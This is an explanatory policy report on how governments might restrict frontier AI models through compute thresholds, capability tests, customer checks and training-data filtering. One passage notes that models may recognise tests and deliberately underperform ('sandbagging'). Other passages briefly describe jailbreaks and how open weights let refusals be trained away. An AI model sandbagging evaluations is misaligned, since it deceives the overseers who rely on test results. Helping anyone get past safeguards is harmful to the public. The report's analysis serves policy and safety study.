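# Legal limits on powerful AI models: restricting training data, uses and customers, with military, cyber and biological uses as the main cases

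## What can a government restrict about a powerful AI model?

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that can do many kinds of work, from writing software to answering scientific questions, because its developer trained it on a very large and varied body of data. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. A government can restrict the data used to train such a model, how people use it, or which customers may have it. Criminal law already forbids hacking, fraud and the release of a pathogen, whatever tool the offender uses. Restrictions on data, uses and customers apply before anyone has been harmed, so they also affect people who mean no harm.

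### From raw data to a released model

A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. Training adjusts these numbers to correct the model's errors. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, distinguishes the model from the "system", the finished product that combines one or more models with an interface, data feeds and guardrails. Bills in US state legislatures often use the two words loosely, although a duty on the model can fall on a different company from a duty on the system.

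The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey produced with guidance from over 100 experts, describes the stages of making a model. Developers first collect and clean text, images and other material, much of it from the internet. They can also use data filtering to remove material they do not want the model to learn. In pre-training, they train the model on the remaining data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on smaller, chosen datasets or on people's ratings of its answers. Fine-tuning shapes how the model behaves and can make it better at a particular kind of work. Developers alternate fine-tuning with tests, then build the model into a product, release it, and continue to monitor and update it.

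A rule could apply at any of these stages, and who must obey it depends on the stage. Some of the rules below are in force somewhere, and others are only proposed.

| Stage | Example of a rule | Who bears the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Give hazardous data only to verified researchers | Data holder |
| Training | Report foreign customers who rent large amounts of computing power | Cloud company |
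| Testing | Test for dangerous abilities, or admit outside auditors | Developer |
| Release | Obtain government approval first | Developer |
| Access | Verify customers and screen their requests | Developer, or the company that built the product |
| Use | Keep away from a forbidden activity, or have a person sign off on decisions | Company offering the product, or the user |

How a developer releases a model determines how much control remains afterwards. With API access, customers send requests over the internet and the weights stay on the provider's computers, so the provider can watch for abuse, close an account, or fix a fault for everyone at once. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model this way without handing over the weights. An open-weight release lets anyone download the weights and run the model on their own computers. Bengio and colleagues credit open-weight models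 with letting outside researchers examine them, poorer institutions build on them, and users keep sensitive data on their own machines. But nobody can recall the weights after release, because even if a hosting site removes its copy, the copies people have already made will still work.

Developers also add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. They train the model to refuse certain requests and run separate programs that screen its inputs and outputs. They tend to use several safeguards together because each one can fail. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and sometimes rewording a request is enough. Bengio and colleagues describe a project that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models from members of the public. People who have a model's weights can get around the safeguards more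 easily, by training away the refusals or turning off the screening.

### Data, uses and customers

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting training data by sorting biological data into five levels according to how much they would help a model acquire dangerous abilities. The lowest level holds the vast majority of biological data and carries no restriction. The highest covers data on changes that make viruses with pandemic potential spread more easily, cause worse disease or escape immunity. For especially sensitive data, approved scientists would run their code on a secured computer and take away only checked results. The duty would fall on the data holder, who would have to know who is requesting data before releasing it.

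At present, developers decide for themselves which training data to leave out. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios that no expert-backed guidance exists on which data pose a meaningful risk, so some frontier developers guess and voluntarily exclude viral data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) adds that if the data remain on the web, somebody else can fine-tune the model on them later. A government can also require developers to exclude risky data. The US Federal Trade Commission has acted against developers after the fact in privacy cases, ordering companies to delete whole models built on misused personal data.

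A limit on uses forbids an activity without changing the model. Illinois banned AI therapy chatbots in August 2025, and several US cities have barred their police from using facial recognition. The company that offers the product, or the person or agency that uses it, must comply, and the underlying model stays lawful for everything else. Developers also set such limits in their acceptable use policies, the contract terms that restrict what customers may do. Those terms bind only the people who agreed to them, and the developer can change them.

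*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, shows how a limit on customers could work. It would rank biological AI tools by risk and require providers to check users' identity and legitimacy before giving them access to the riskier ones. Banks call these know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Since 2021 the United States has tried to extend KYC rules to cloud companies, which rent out the computers on which most developers train and run their models. In June 2026 it went further by issuing an order against named models of the developer Anthropic.

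People disagree about who should have the legal duty to prevent harm. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a guide for American lawmakers, describes a supply chain of chip makers, cloud companies, data suppliers, developers, "deployers" (companies that build products on a model), online platforms and end users. One company can have several of these roles. Google rents out computing, supplies data through YouTube, develops models and sells products built on them. Curl and Rozenshtein start from a principle of accident law, that the duty should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, but concede that people will disagree about who that is.

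Rules on chipmakers and cloud companies are easy to enforce because only a handful of firms make advanced chips and a handful rent them out. But these rules are blunt, because a chip restriction slows medical research as much as weapons research. Rules on deployers and users can target harmful purposes, since deployers and users know what the model is for, but there are far more of them and some will lie. Cloud companies have the further advantage that they already measure how much computing each customer uses and can cut off access immediately.

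### Why the purpose is hard to see

All of these rules face the problem of dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or tool can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches software for flaws, found a critical one in a widely used database engine. An attacker who finds a flaw can use it to break in, while a defender who finds it first can repair it. The search looks much the same in both cases. Someone who asks a model how best to break into a particular network may be a criminal or a consultant hired by the network's owner to test it.

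Virology has the same difficulty. A model that can discuss in detail how a virus infects cells could speed up work on a vaccine or help someone trying to build a weapon, depending on who is asking. Restrictions can therefore cause deaths as well as prevent them. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this concern about the five-level scheme for virus data, which it otherwise praises. Bloomfield and colleagues would partly address the problem by lifting the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, though this helps only once somebody has recognised the outbreak.

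In the list that Bengio and colleagues give, misuse falls under four headings:

- criminal use of AI-generated content, such as scams, blackmail and sexual images of people who never consented
- influence and manipulation
- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons

Military use is not among them. It does not fit the idea of misuse well, because the user is often a government acting within its own law. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, did count autonomous weapons and state surveillance as possible misuses. They defined misuse as the intentional use of AI to cause harmful outcomes, and admitted that what counts as harmful is a political question.

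### The trade-off between misuse and use

Anderljung and Hazell also gave the problem its standard form. Nearly every attempt to stop bad uses hinders some good ones, and they named this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. To judge a proposed restriction they multiply two ratios:

Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of good uses caught by mistake) × (effect on the misuses caught ÷ effect on the good uses caught)

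When the product of the value ratio and the targetedness ratio is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than the value it destroys, leaving aside the cost of running it. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is a misuse, and that a misuse does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary use does good. The value ratio is then about 0.1. A filter that blocks 90 percent of misuses and 1 percent of good uses has a targetedness ratio of 90, so the product is 9. If the filter blocks 10 percent of good uses instead, the product drops to 0.9. If a misuse does a million times as much harm as an ordinary use does good, the value ratio rises to 100, and the product is 180 even when the filter blocks half of all good uses.

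This arithmetic explains why arguments about catastrophic misuse so often end in support for blunt restrictions. Their weakest point is the figure that decides the answer, which for a rare disaster is close to a guess because nobody can count misuses that have not happened yet.

Anderljung and Hazell accept that restrictions on what a model can do, or on who can reach it, are often poorly targeted. They think such restrictions are justified where later measures will not suffice, the harm is large, and a reasonably precise restriction exists. In 2021 two researchers turned a drug-discovery model towards toxic molecules, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates within hours on an ordinary laptop. Defence against a chemical attack is difficult and few legitimate users need such a list, so Anderljung and Hazell would offer these models only through an API, block results above a set level of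 toxicity, and let researchers with good reasons apply for an exception. Fraudulent emails that imitate a trusted sender are hard to restrict precisely, because they read much like honest marketing and a model that could not write them would be a poor writing tool. Anderljung and Hazell instead recommend that providers log suspicious requests and investigate the accounts behind them.

### Limits on the model or punishment for the act

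Some people think governments should regulate how AI models are used but not the models themselves. a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, compares a model to a hammer. The law punishes a person who injures someone with a hammer, but there is no separate code for making hammers. In its view, rules on development burden small companies and do not change whether a fraudster is liable. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison (2024) quotes, similarly argued that if the makers of general-purpose tools were liable for misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could make them. Howard wanted rules for high-risk applications, such as those in health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

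*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) makes a scholarly version of the case that does not depend on anyone's investments. It recommends that regulators choose their targets by what a system does and the consequences, and use technical properties only in narrow circumstances, because measures such as model size or computing power soon go out of date. American state legislatures have largely taken this approach already. ICLE's review of state AI bills found that most do not regulate how anyone builds an AI system.

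Punishment, however, works only if a court can reach the offender and at least partly repair the harm. Curl and Rozenshtein note that users become liable only after the damage is done, and that malicious users can hide behind anonymous accounts and foreign servers. Fraud fits the hammer comparison fairly well, since victims can recover money and the threat of prison deters some offenders, but an engineered pandemic does not. The law also does not treat every tool like a hammer. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts many of the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves.

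Supporters of limits on the model base their argument on cases of this second kind. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that developers should release frontier models, by API or openly, only when the government can assure the public that they are safe. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie recalls that Britain's Labour Party promised in 2024 to place binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Labour based that promise on what models might one day be able to do, and Ritchie argues that models now have those abilities.

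Even if that argument holds, government testing before release faces a practical objection. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that no test can cover every task, tool and setting a model will meet, including tools that do not yet exist. It proposed evaluating systems continuously while they are in use, under rules closer to those for drivers and doctors. This is an argument against relying on a single, permanent certificate. It is weaker against a rule that keeps a hazardous dataset from unknown buyers or makes a provider check its customers, since neither requires anyone to predict everything a model might do. Both do require someone to decide which data and models are dangerous enough to cover.

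## Which models would the limits cover?

To obey a law on powerful models, a developer has to know whether the law covers its model. Legislators have tried five kinds of test. The most common is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The others are the model's capabilities in testing, the kind of data it was trained on, the size of its developer, and how close it comes to the best models available at the time. Most laws start from training compute and add one or two of the others.

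### The figures in law

The European Union's AI Act reserves its strictest duties on general-purpose models for those "with systemic risk". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes these as the most advanced models at a given time, or models with an equivalent impact. Under the law as it stood in July 2026, reproduced in the Commission's *Article 51*, a model can qualify in two ways. Technical tests may show that it has "high impact capabilities", or the Commission may decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Officials need not first test a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), because the law presumes that it has high impact capabilities.

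California's threshold is ten times higher. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that the developer adds later. The law also covers developers that have only begun training but intend to use that much compute. Developers have heavier duties if they and their affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

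New York first passed a bill with a different test, then dropped that test. The replacement bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copied California's two figures. The law firm Davis Polk confirms that both are in the final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports the same figures for Illinois.

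The 10^26 figure had already appeared in a presidential order, the Executive Office of the President's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which made companies report on large training runs. The order set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

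| Rule | Training compute | Other tests | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Capability tests, or a Commission decision | In force |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Heavier duties above $500 million revenue | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 FLOP | Heavier duties above $500 million revenue | From January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Heavier duties above $500 million revenue | From January 1, 2027 |
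| US order of 2023 | More than 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for mainly biological sequence data | A definition by capability | Revoked |

### A worked example

Engineers estimate the compute of a training run with a simple rule:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the weights takes about four more. Some models use only some of their weights for each token, in which case only those weights are counted.

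Training a model with 500 billion parameters, all active, on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is six times the EU threshold, so the EU presumption applies, but it is below 10^26 FLOP, so the three state laws do not cover the model. To cross the state threshold, the developer would have to train the same model on more than 33 trillion tokens, or use another 4 × 10^25 FLOP for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

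Training a biological model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of DNA takes 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, one five-hundredth as much as the first model. The 2023 order would have covered the biological model but not the first model.

### Why legislators start from compute

Before training begins, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use, and an outsider can check the figure against the chips and electricity used. California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether other people can verify the answer.

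Compute has also been a fair guide to ability. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, describes the "scaling laws", the finding that a model's prediction errors shrink at a predictable rate as developers add compute and data. A regulator who knew the size of a planned run could therefore roughly guess what sort of model it would produce. Only a few rich companies could afford the largest runs, so the burden fell only on them. Caputo adds that EU officials cannot test every general-purpose model. They can use the 10^25 figure to decide where to look, so it probably matters more than the word "presumption" suggests.

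Compute is only a proxy for a model's capabilities. Avin's *AI Regulation*, an early blueprint for licensing large training runs, cites a tentative proposal to set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The proposal came with the caveat that compute is a crude measure and that rules should ideally depend on specific dangerous capabilities.

### Where compute misleads

Better training methods let a developer reach the same ability with less compute. Suppose an ability takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP today and the compute needed halves every year. In two years a developer could reach it with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and no state law would apply. Chips also get cheaper, so more companies can afford training runs above the threshold. A fixed threshold therefore misses capable models that were trained efficiently and covers a growing number of large models that are no longer near the frontier.

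The number of models above regulatory compute thresholds is expected to grow quickly. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* puts the number above 10^26 FLOP at only a handful, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass the EU's lower threshold within months.

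Thresholds based on training compute also miss the computation a model does when it is used. "Reasoning" models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they often do better the longer they work. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the 500-billion-parameter model above needs about 10^15 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens and about 10^18 to work through a million. Caputo argued that the EU's wording, which counts only compute used for training, would need a very broad reading to cover this computation. California's law closes part of the gap by counting reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to reason. Caputo was writing when leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest pretraining runs. Pretraining has since improved quickly again, but this does not weaken the objection much, because the objection requires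 only that developers have some other way to make models more capable.

A developer can also train a small model on a larger model's outputs, a method called distillation. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens of such outputs uses 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well under every general threshold, and the small model can gain much of the larger model's knowledge. New York's first version covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The replacement definitions contain no such clause. The EU's AI Act handles distillation better, because a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya counts the computation used to generate synthetic data. That wording could cover the computation used to produce the larger model's outputs, but it may not cover the computation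 used to train the larger model.

Small specialised models fall outside the limits most easily. The state laws apply only to models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, so they don't cover a model trained only on viral genomes, however much compute it used. The drug-discovery model that generated 40,000 toxic molecules in 2021 was similarly narrow. The 2023 order set a lower compute threshold for models trained on biological sequences, in order to cover narrow models in that domain. But a threshold based on domain works only for dangers that someone has anticipated, and this one would have missed the drug-discovery model, which was a chemistry model.

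### Revenue, cost and distance from the frontier

Applying the limits only to large developers spares small companies paperwork. As SB 53 went through California's legislature, lawmakers raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, exempting more companies from the heavier duties, according to a California State Assembly analysis. But a developer's revenue has little to do with how dangerous its models are. A new company with billions of dollars from investors and no product yet could train one of the world's most capable models and still avoid those duties.

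Training cost is a better measure, but it changes with the price of chips. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train at average cloud prices, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The two thresholds are equal when a dollar buys 10^18 operations. When a dollar buys twice as many, a run of 10^26 operations costs only $50 million, and a developer has to reach 2 × 10^26 before the law applies. The cost condition would therefore have exempted larger training runs each year as computing got cheaper, without any vote to change the law.

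Legislators could instead tie the threshold to the frontier, for example by covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. The EU's phrase about the most advanced models at a given time would have a similar effect. Such a rule keeps the number of covered models small and never goes out of date. But a model that can help someone make a weapon remains just as dangerous once a better model appears, and the rule would stop covering it at about the time many more people could afford to copy it. California's legislature acknowledged this in SB 53, finding that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be needed.

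A more modest answer is to revise the number from time to time, and on paper the EU has the better law for this. The Commission can change the 10^25 figure itself, and Article 51 requires it to do so when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. California's Department of Technology can only recommend a change to the legislature. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General adjust the definitions, but the final law does not. In practice the EU figure has not changed, and Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had asked it to. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) had described an internal note that prioritized a review of the compute threshold that year and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk.

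### Testing what a model can do

All of these difficulties come from measuring something other than the danger. The 2023 order defined a "dual-use foundation model" by the danger itself. The definition covered large models that could, for instance, make it substantially easier for non-experts to make biological or chemical weapons, or enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. It included models that would need some easy modification first, and models whose developers had added safeguards. Including models with safeguards was sensible, because people often get around them.

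The word "substantially" is hard to apply. A test produces a score, but someone has to decide which score means that a model gives too much help. The answer also depends on the comparison, since a model may help a novice far more than a textbook would but hardly more than another model that anyone can download. If the government publishes the test, developers can train for it, but if it keeps the test secret, as with the classified US benchmark for cyber ability, they cannot easily predict or dispute the result.

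Models may also do worse on a test than they could. Some can recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Researchers call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging". A low score can therefore mean that the model lacks the ability, that it held back, or that the testers did not try hard enough. A developer that faces restrictions if its model scores high has little reason to find out which. Neither sandbagging nor weak testing can lower a compute figure, because it comes from records of what the chips did.

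Test results also come late. By the time anyone can test a finished model, its weights could be stolen and staff may already be using it inside the company. Developers can test partly trained versions, but some abilities appear only near the end of training or after fine-tuning.

The right trigger therefore depends on the restriction. A rule about training data has to apply before training starts, so it can be based only on planned compute or the domain of the data. A rule about who may use a model should wait for test results, because a rule based on compute alone would restrict many harmless models. A regulator can also use both in sequence, first using compute to decide which developers must test their models, then using the results to decide what happens next. The EU's law allows this, and the 2023 order paired its capability definition with compute figures meant to apply only until officials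 wrote better ones.

### Thresholds in developers' own frameworks

For now, developers mostly set the capability thresholds themselves. They publish them in frontier safety frameworks, which describe dangerous levels of ability and the safeguards the company will add when a model reaches them. California's law requires large frontier developers to publish such thresholds but lets them choose the levels.

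*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. According to the paper, a good framework first states how much risk the company will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm, and then turns this into pairs of measurable conditions. For example, a company might promise that if novices using the model complete a test task twice as often as novices using a search engine, its filters must stop 99 percent of harmful requests before release, and that it will pause if they cannot.

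The twelve companies' overall scores ranged from 34 percent for Anthropic to 8 percent for Cohere, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best practice of its peers on every point would have scored 54 percent, so part of the gap comes from companies' choices rather than immature science. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Most frameworks used noncommittal phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development.

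These grades measure companies' written promises, which may be better or worse than what the companies do, and grading involves a good deal of judgement. Companies also revise their frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions weakened earlier commitments without a clear reason. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors. Under such a promise, once one company releases a dangerous model, the others can release their own without breaking it.

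## Can rules on training data keep dangerous abilities out of a model?

Data filtering is meant to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge, so that a jailbreak has little to extract. Most safeguards instead leave the knowledge in the model and try to stop people from extracting it. A government could require developers to filter their training data, or it could control the most dangerous data so that few developers obtain it. Experiments since 2025 show that filtering can work well on scientific knowledge, but also that anyone with the right material can later give a filtered model the missing knowledge.

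### How filtering works

A developer first has to define which material is hazardous. "Biology" is far too broad, and "instructions for a weapon" is too narrow because much of what a weapon-maker needs to know appears in ordinary scientific papers. In practice, researchers list the topics they want to remove or collect example documents on those topics.

The developer then screens every document in the training data, usually with a classifier because there are far too many for people to read. The classifier is a small model that scores how likely each document is to be hazardous, and the developer removes every document that scores above a chosen cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more hazardous documents but also removes more harmless ones.

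Suppose a dataset has a billion documents and one in 10,000 is hazardous. A classifier that catches 95 percent of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others will remove 95,000 hazardous documents and about 10 million harmless ones. The model will still be trained on the 5,000 hazardous documents that the classifier misses.

Next, the developer trains the model on what remains. To check whether the filter worked, researchers train a second model on the unfiltered data and give both models the same tests, covering the hazardous subject and ordinary ones. A good filter lowers scores on the hazardous subject without changing the others. Training two models is expensive, so most published experiments use models far smaller than frontier ones.

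### The Deep Ignorance experiments

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most detailed public tests of filtering training data. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Each run took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a four-thousandth of California's threshold.

O'Brien and colleagues chose topics close to biological weapons, such as dual-use virology, rather than real weapons instructions. They measured knowledge of these topics with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Some of its questions are easy to guess. Always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent right, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

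Their filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for words on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from about 24,000 papers on the hazardous topics. About 92 percent of documents contained few or none of these words and passed at once. A classifier then judged the rest. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent as much computing as training the model. In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and dropped every document the blocklist flagged.

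The filtered models did no better than chance on the hazardous topics when they could not compare the possible answers side by side. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on hazardous-topic text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training.

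O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is still not much fine-tuning, because anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect an attacker to have more trouble finding good data. Producing the WMDP tests and the documents behind them cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous data would be harder to get. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that someone who already had suitable data could undo the filtering in a protein model for less than $100 of computing.

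The filter also gave no protection against hazardous text in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily after reading the summary of a research paper, and the filtered models did well on them when the prompt included the summary. A second technique, which disrupts the model's internal processing of hazardous text, reduced this problem, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the text can also read it without a model. This is reassuring for single facts, but less so for a model that can search hundreds of papers and combine their findings.

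The same weakness could be useful for a model behind an API. The provider could train the model on filtered data and give only trusted users' sessions access to a database of the missing material.

Filtering seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Earlier researchers found that removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a model can be abusive without learning any particular fact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

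### What developers have done

In 2025 Anthropic tested its own filter by removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and training a medium-sized model on the rest (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). Filtering lowered accuracy on questions about such weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance, or one third. Other abilities did not fall significantly. The effect was modest, and the model knew little about these weapons even without the filter.

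The experiment also showed that filters are hard to judge in advance. Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of classifier, and the one built on their strongest model did best on a set of sample documents. But when they added it as a second check on the real training data, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the samples, which a language model had written, did not resemble real documents. A regulator that approved filters by their scores on a sample could be misled in the same way.

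Anthropic has since decided against relying on filtering to prevent chemical and biological misuse. According to a member of its safeguards staff, removing only text directly about weapons had little effect. A filter broad enough to do more would probably have removed so much chemistry and biology that the model became much less useful to scientists. The company gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how good its filter was.

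A developer could avoid that loss by training a model whose hazardous knowledge can be removed later. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes one such method, GRAM, which Anthropic developed with the company AE Studio. The developer adds a separate group of weights, or module, for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, only the virology module changes, so deleting that module removes the ability. With four subjects, a single training run yields 16 possible versions, and the developer could give a vetted laboratory one that includes virology. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, GRAM removed knowledge about as well as filtering did. Anthropic has not used it in any of its Claude models.

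Other developers disclose little about their filters. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote that it filtered the training data of its open-weight model with the weapons filters from GPT-4o. A researcher told the magazine that companies hide such details because of competition and copyright concerns. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for duplicates, personal data and adult content, and leaves filters aimed at individual harms for later. A developer could therefore truthfully say that it filters its data for safety without having removed any virology, so a law would have to name the hazard to be filtered out.

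### Does filtering work in larger models?

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters to see how the effect of filtering changes with model size. Models this small cannot do anything dangerous, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving knowledge of biology. They filtered single tokens as well as whole documents, because a harmless document can contain a hazardous passage, and models can learn from scattered passages. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from phrases in English documents.

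For each filtered model, they estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. At 1.8 billion parameters, the unfiltered model would need about one thirtieth as much compute as the model trained with document filtering, and less than one seven-thousandth as much as the model trained with token filtering. Both gaps grew with model size. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), the technical paper on GRAM, also found that filtering scales well.

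Rathi and Radford tested another common worry, that a model must know a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. Their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

Resistance to fine-tuning is less certain. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used medicine as a stand-in. Their filtered model with a billion parameters needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical text, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. They then tried active suppression, adjusting the weights at intervals during training to make the model worse at predicting a sample of the removed documents. This raised the amount of text needed 20-fold, to about 2 million tokens, with little loss in other areas.

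These figures are far below the 300 million tokens in the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, but they come from tests of how well a model predicts medical text. That depends partly on vocabulary and style, which a model can pick up quickly, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could answer questions. On medical questions, the suppressed model was still behind the ordinary filtered model when Glarou and Jaggi stopped fine-tuning.

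A frontier model might also work out the filtered-out knowledge from the data that remains. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that passed a filter. Nobody has published a comparison of filtered and unfiltered models at frontier scale that would answer it.

### Models trained on genetic sequences

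Some biological models train on DNA or protein sequences instead of text. Filtering their data is simpler in one respect, because sequence databases usually record which organism each sequence came from. The developer can exclude a group of viruses by its label, without using a classifier to identify the topic of each document.

The best-known case is Evo 2, a model trained on about nine trillion DNA base pairs from all domains of life. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi). Bloomfield and colleagues report that the model then did poorly on tests involving viruses that infect humans. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, conclude from later tests that excluding such data is not enough by itself, because further training can restore some of the missing ability.

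To measure the effect of filtering, Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with and without viral data, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Larger models were generally better at predicting how a mutation affects a protein. The filtered models got 99 percent of this improvement on non-viral proteins but only 36 percent on viral ones. The protection was uneven, because one family of viruses accounted for most of the loss in performance and some others showed almost none.

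Someone with the excluded data could also restore the lost ability for about $80 of computing, even in the largest model. The cost rose with model size, but biological models are much smaller than frontier language models. Filtering a biological model's training data therefore gives lasting protection only if the excluded data are hard to get, which a developer cannot ensure alone.

### What a rule could say

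Bloomfield and colleagues would control the data themselves. Their five levels, called Biosecurity Data Levels, grade data by what a model could learn from them:

| Level | What a model could learn |
|---|---|
| 0 | All other biological data, with no restriction |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect |
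| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans, such as how easily they spread |
| 4 | Changes that make a potential pandemic virus worse than known natural strains |

The controls would apply to newly created data and become stricter at each level. A data holder could log every access, limit how much each user downloads, and look for unusual behaviour, such as a large download a week before someone leaves their job. The most sensitive data would be kept on secured computers that work like OpenSAFELY, which researchers in England already use to study health records. The weights of any model trained on these computers with highly hazardous data would have to stay there, so nobody could release them openly. Existing systems were not built for large training runs, so governments would probably have to invest in new ones.

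Bloomfield and colleagues want the definitions to be narrow and clear so that ordinary research can continue. They also argue that tight control of a few datasets would make open release of models safer, because attackers would lack the data for fine-tuning. Their scheme assumes that a model needs laboratory measurements of what viruses do to gain the most dangerous abilities. They admit that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If models can gain those abilities from sequences, many of which are public, the levels would need revision.

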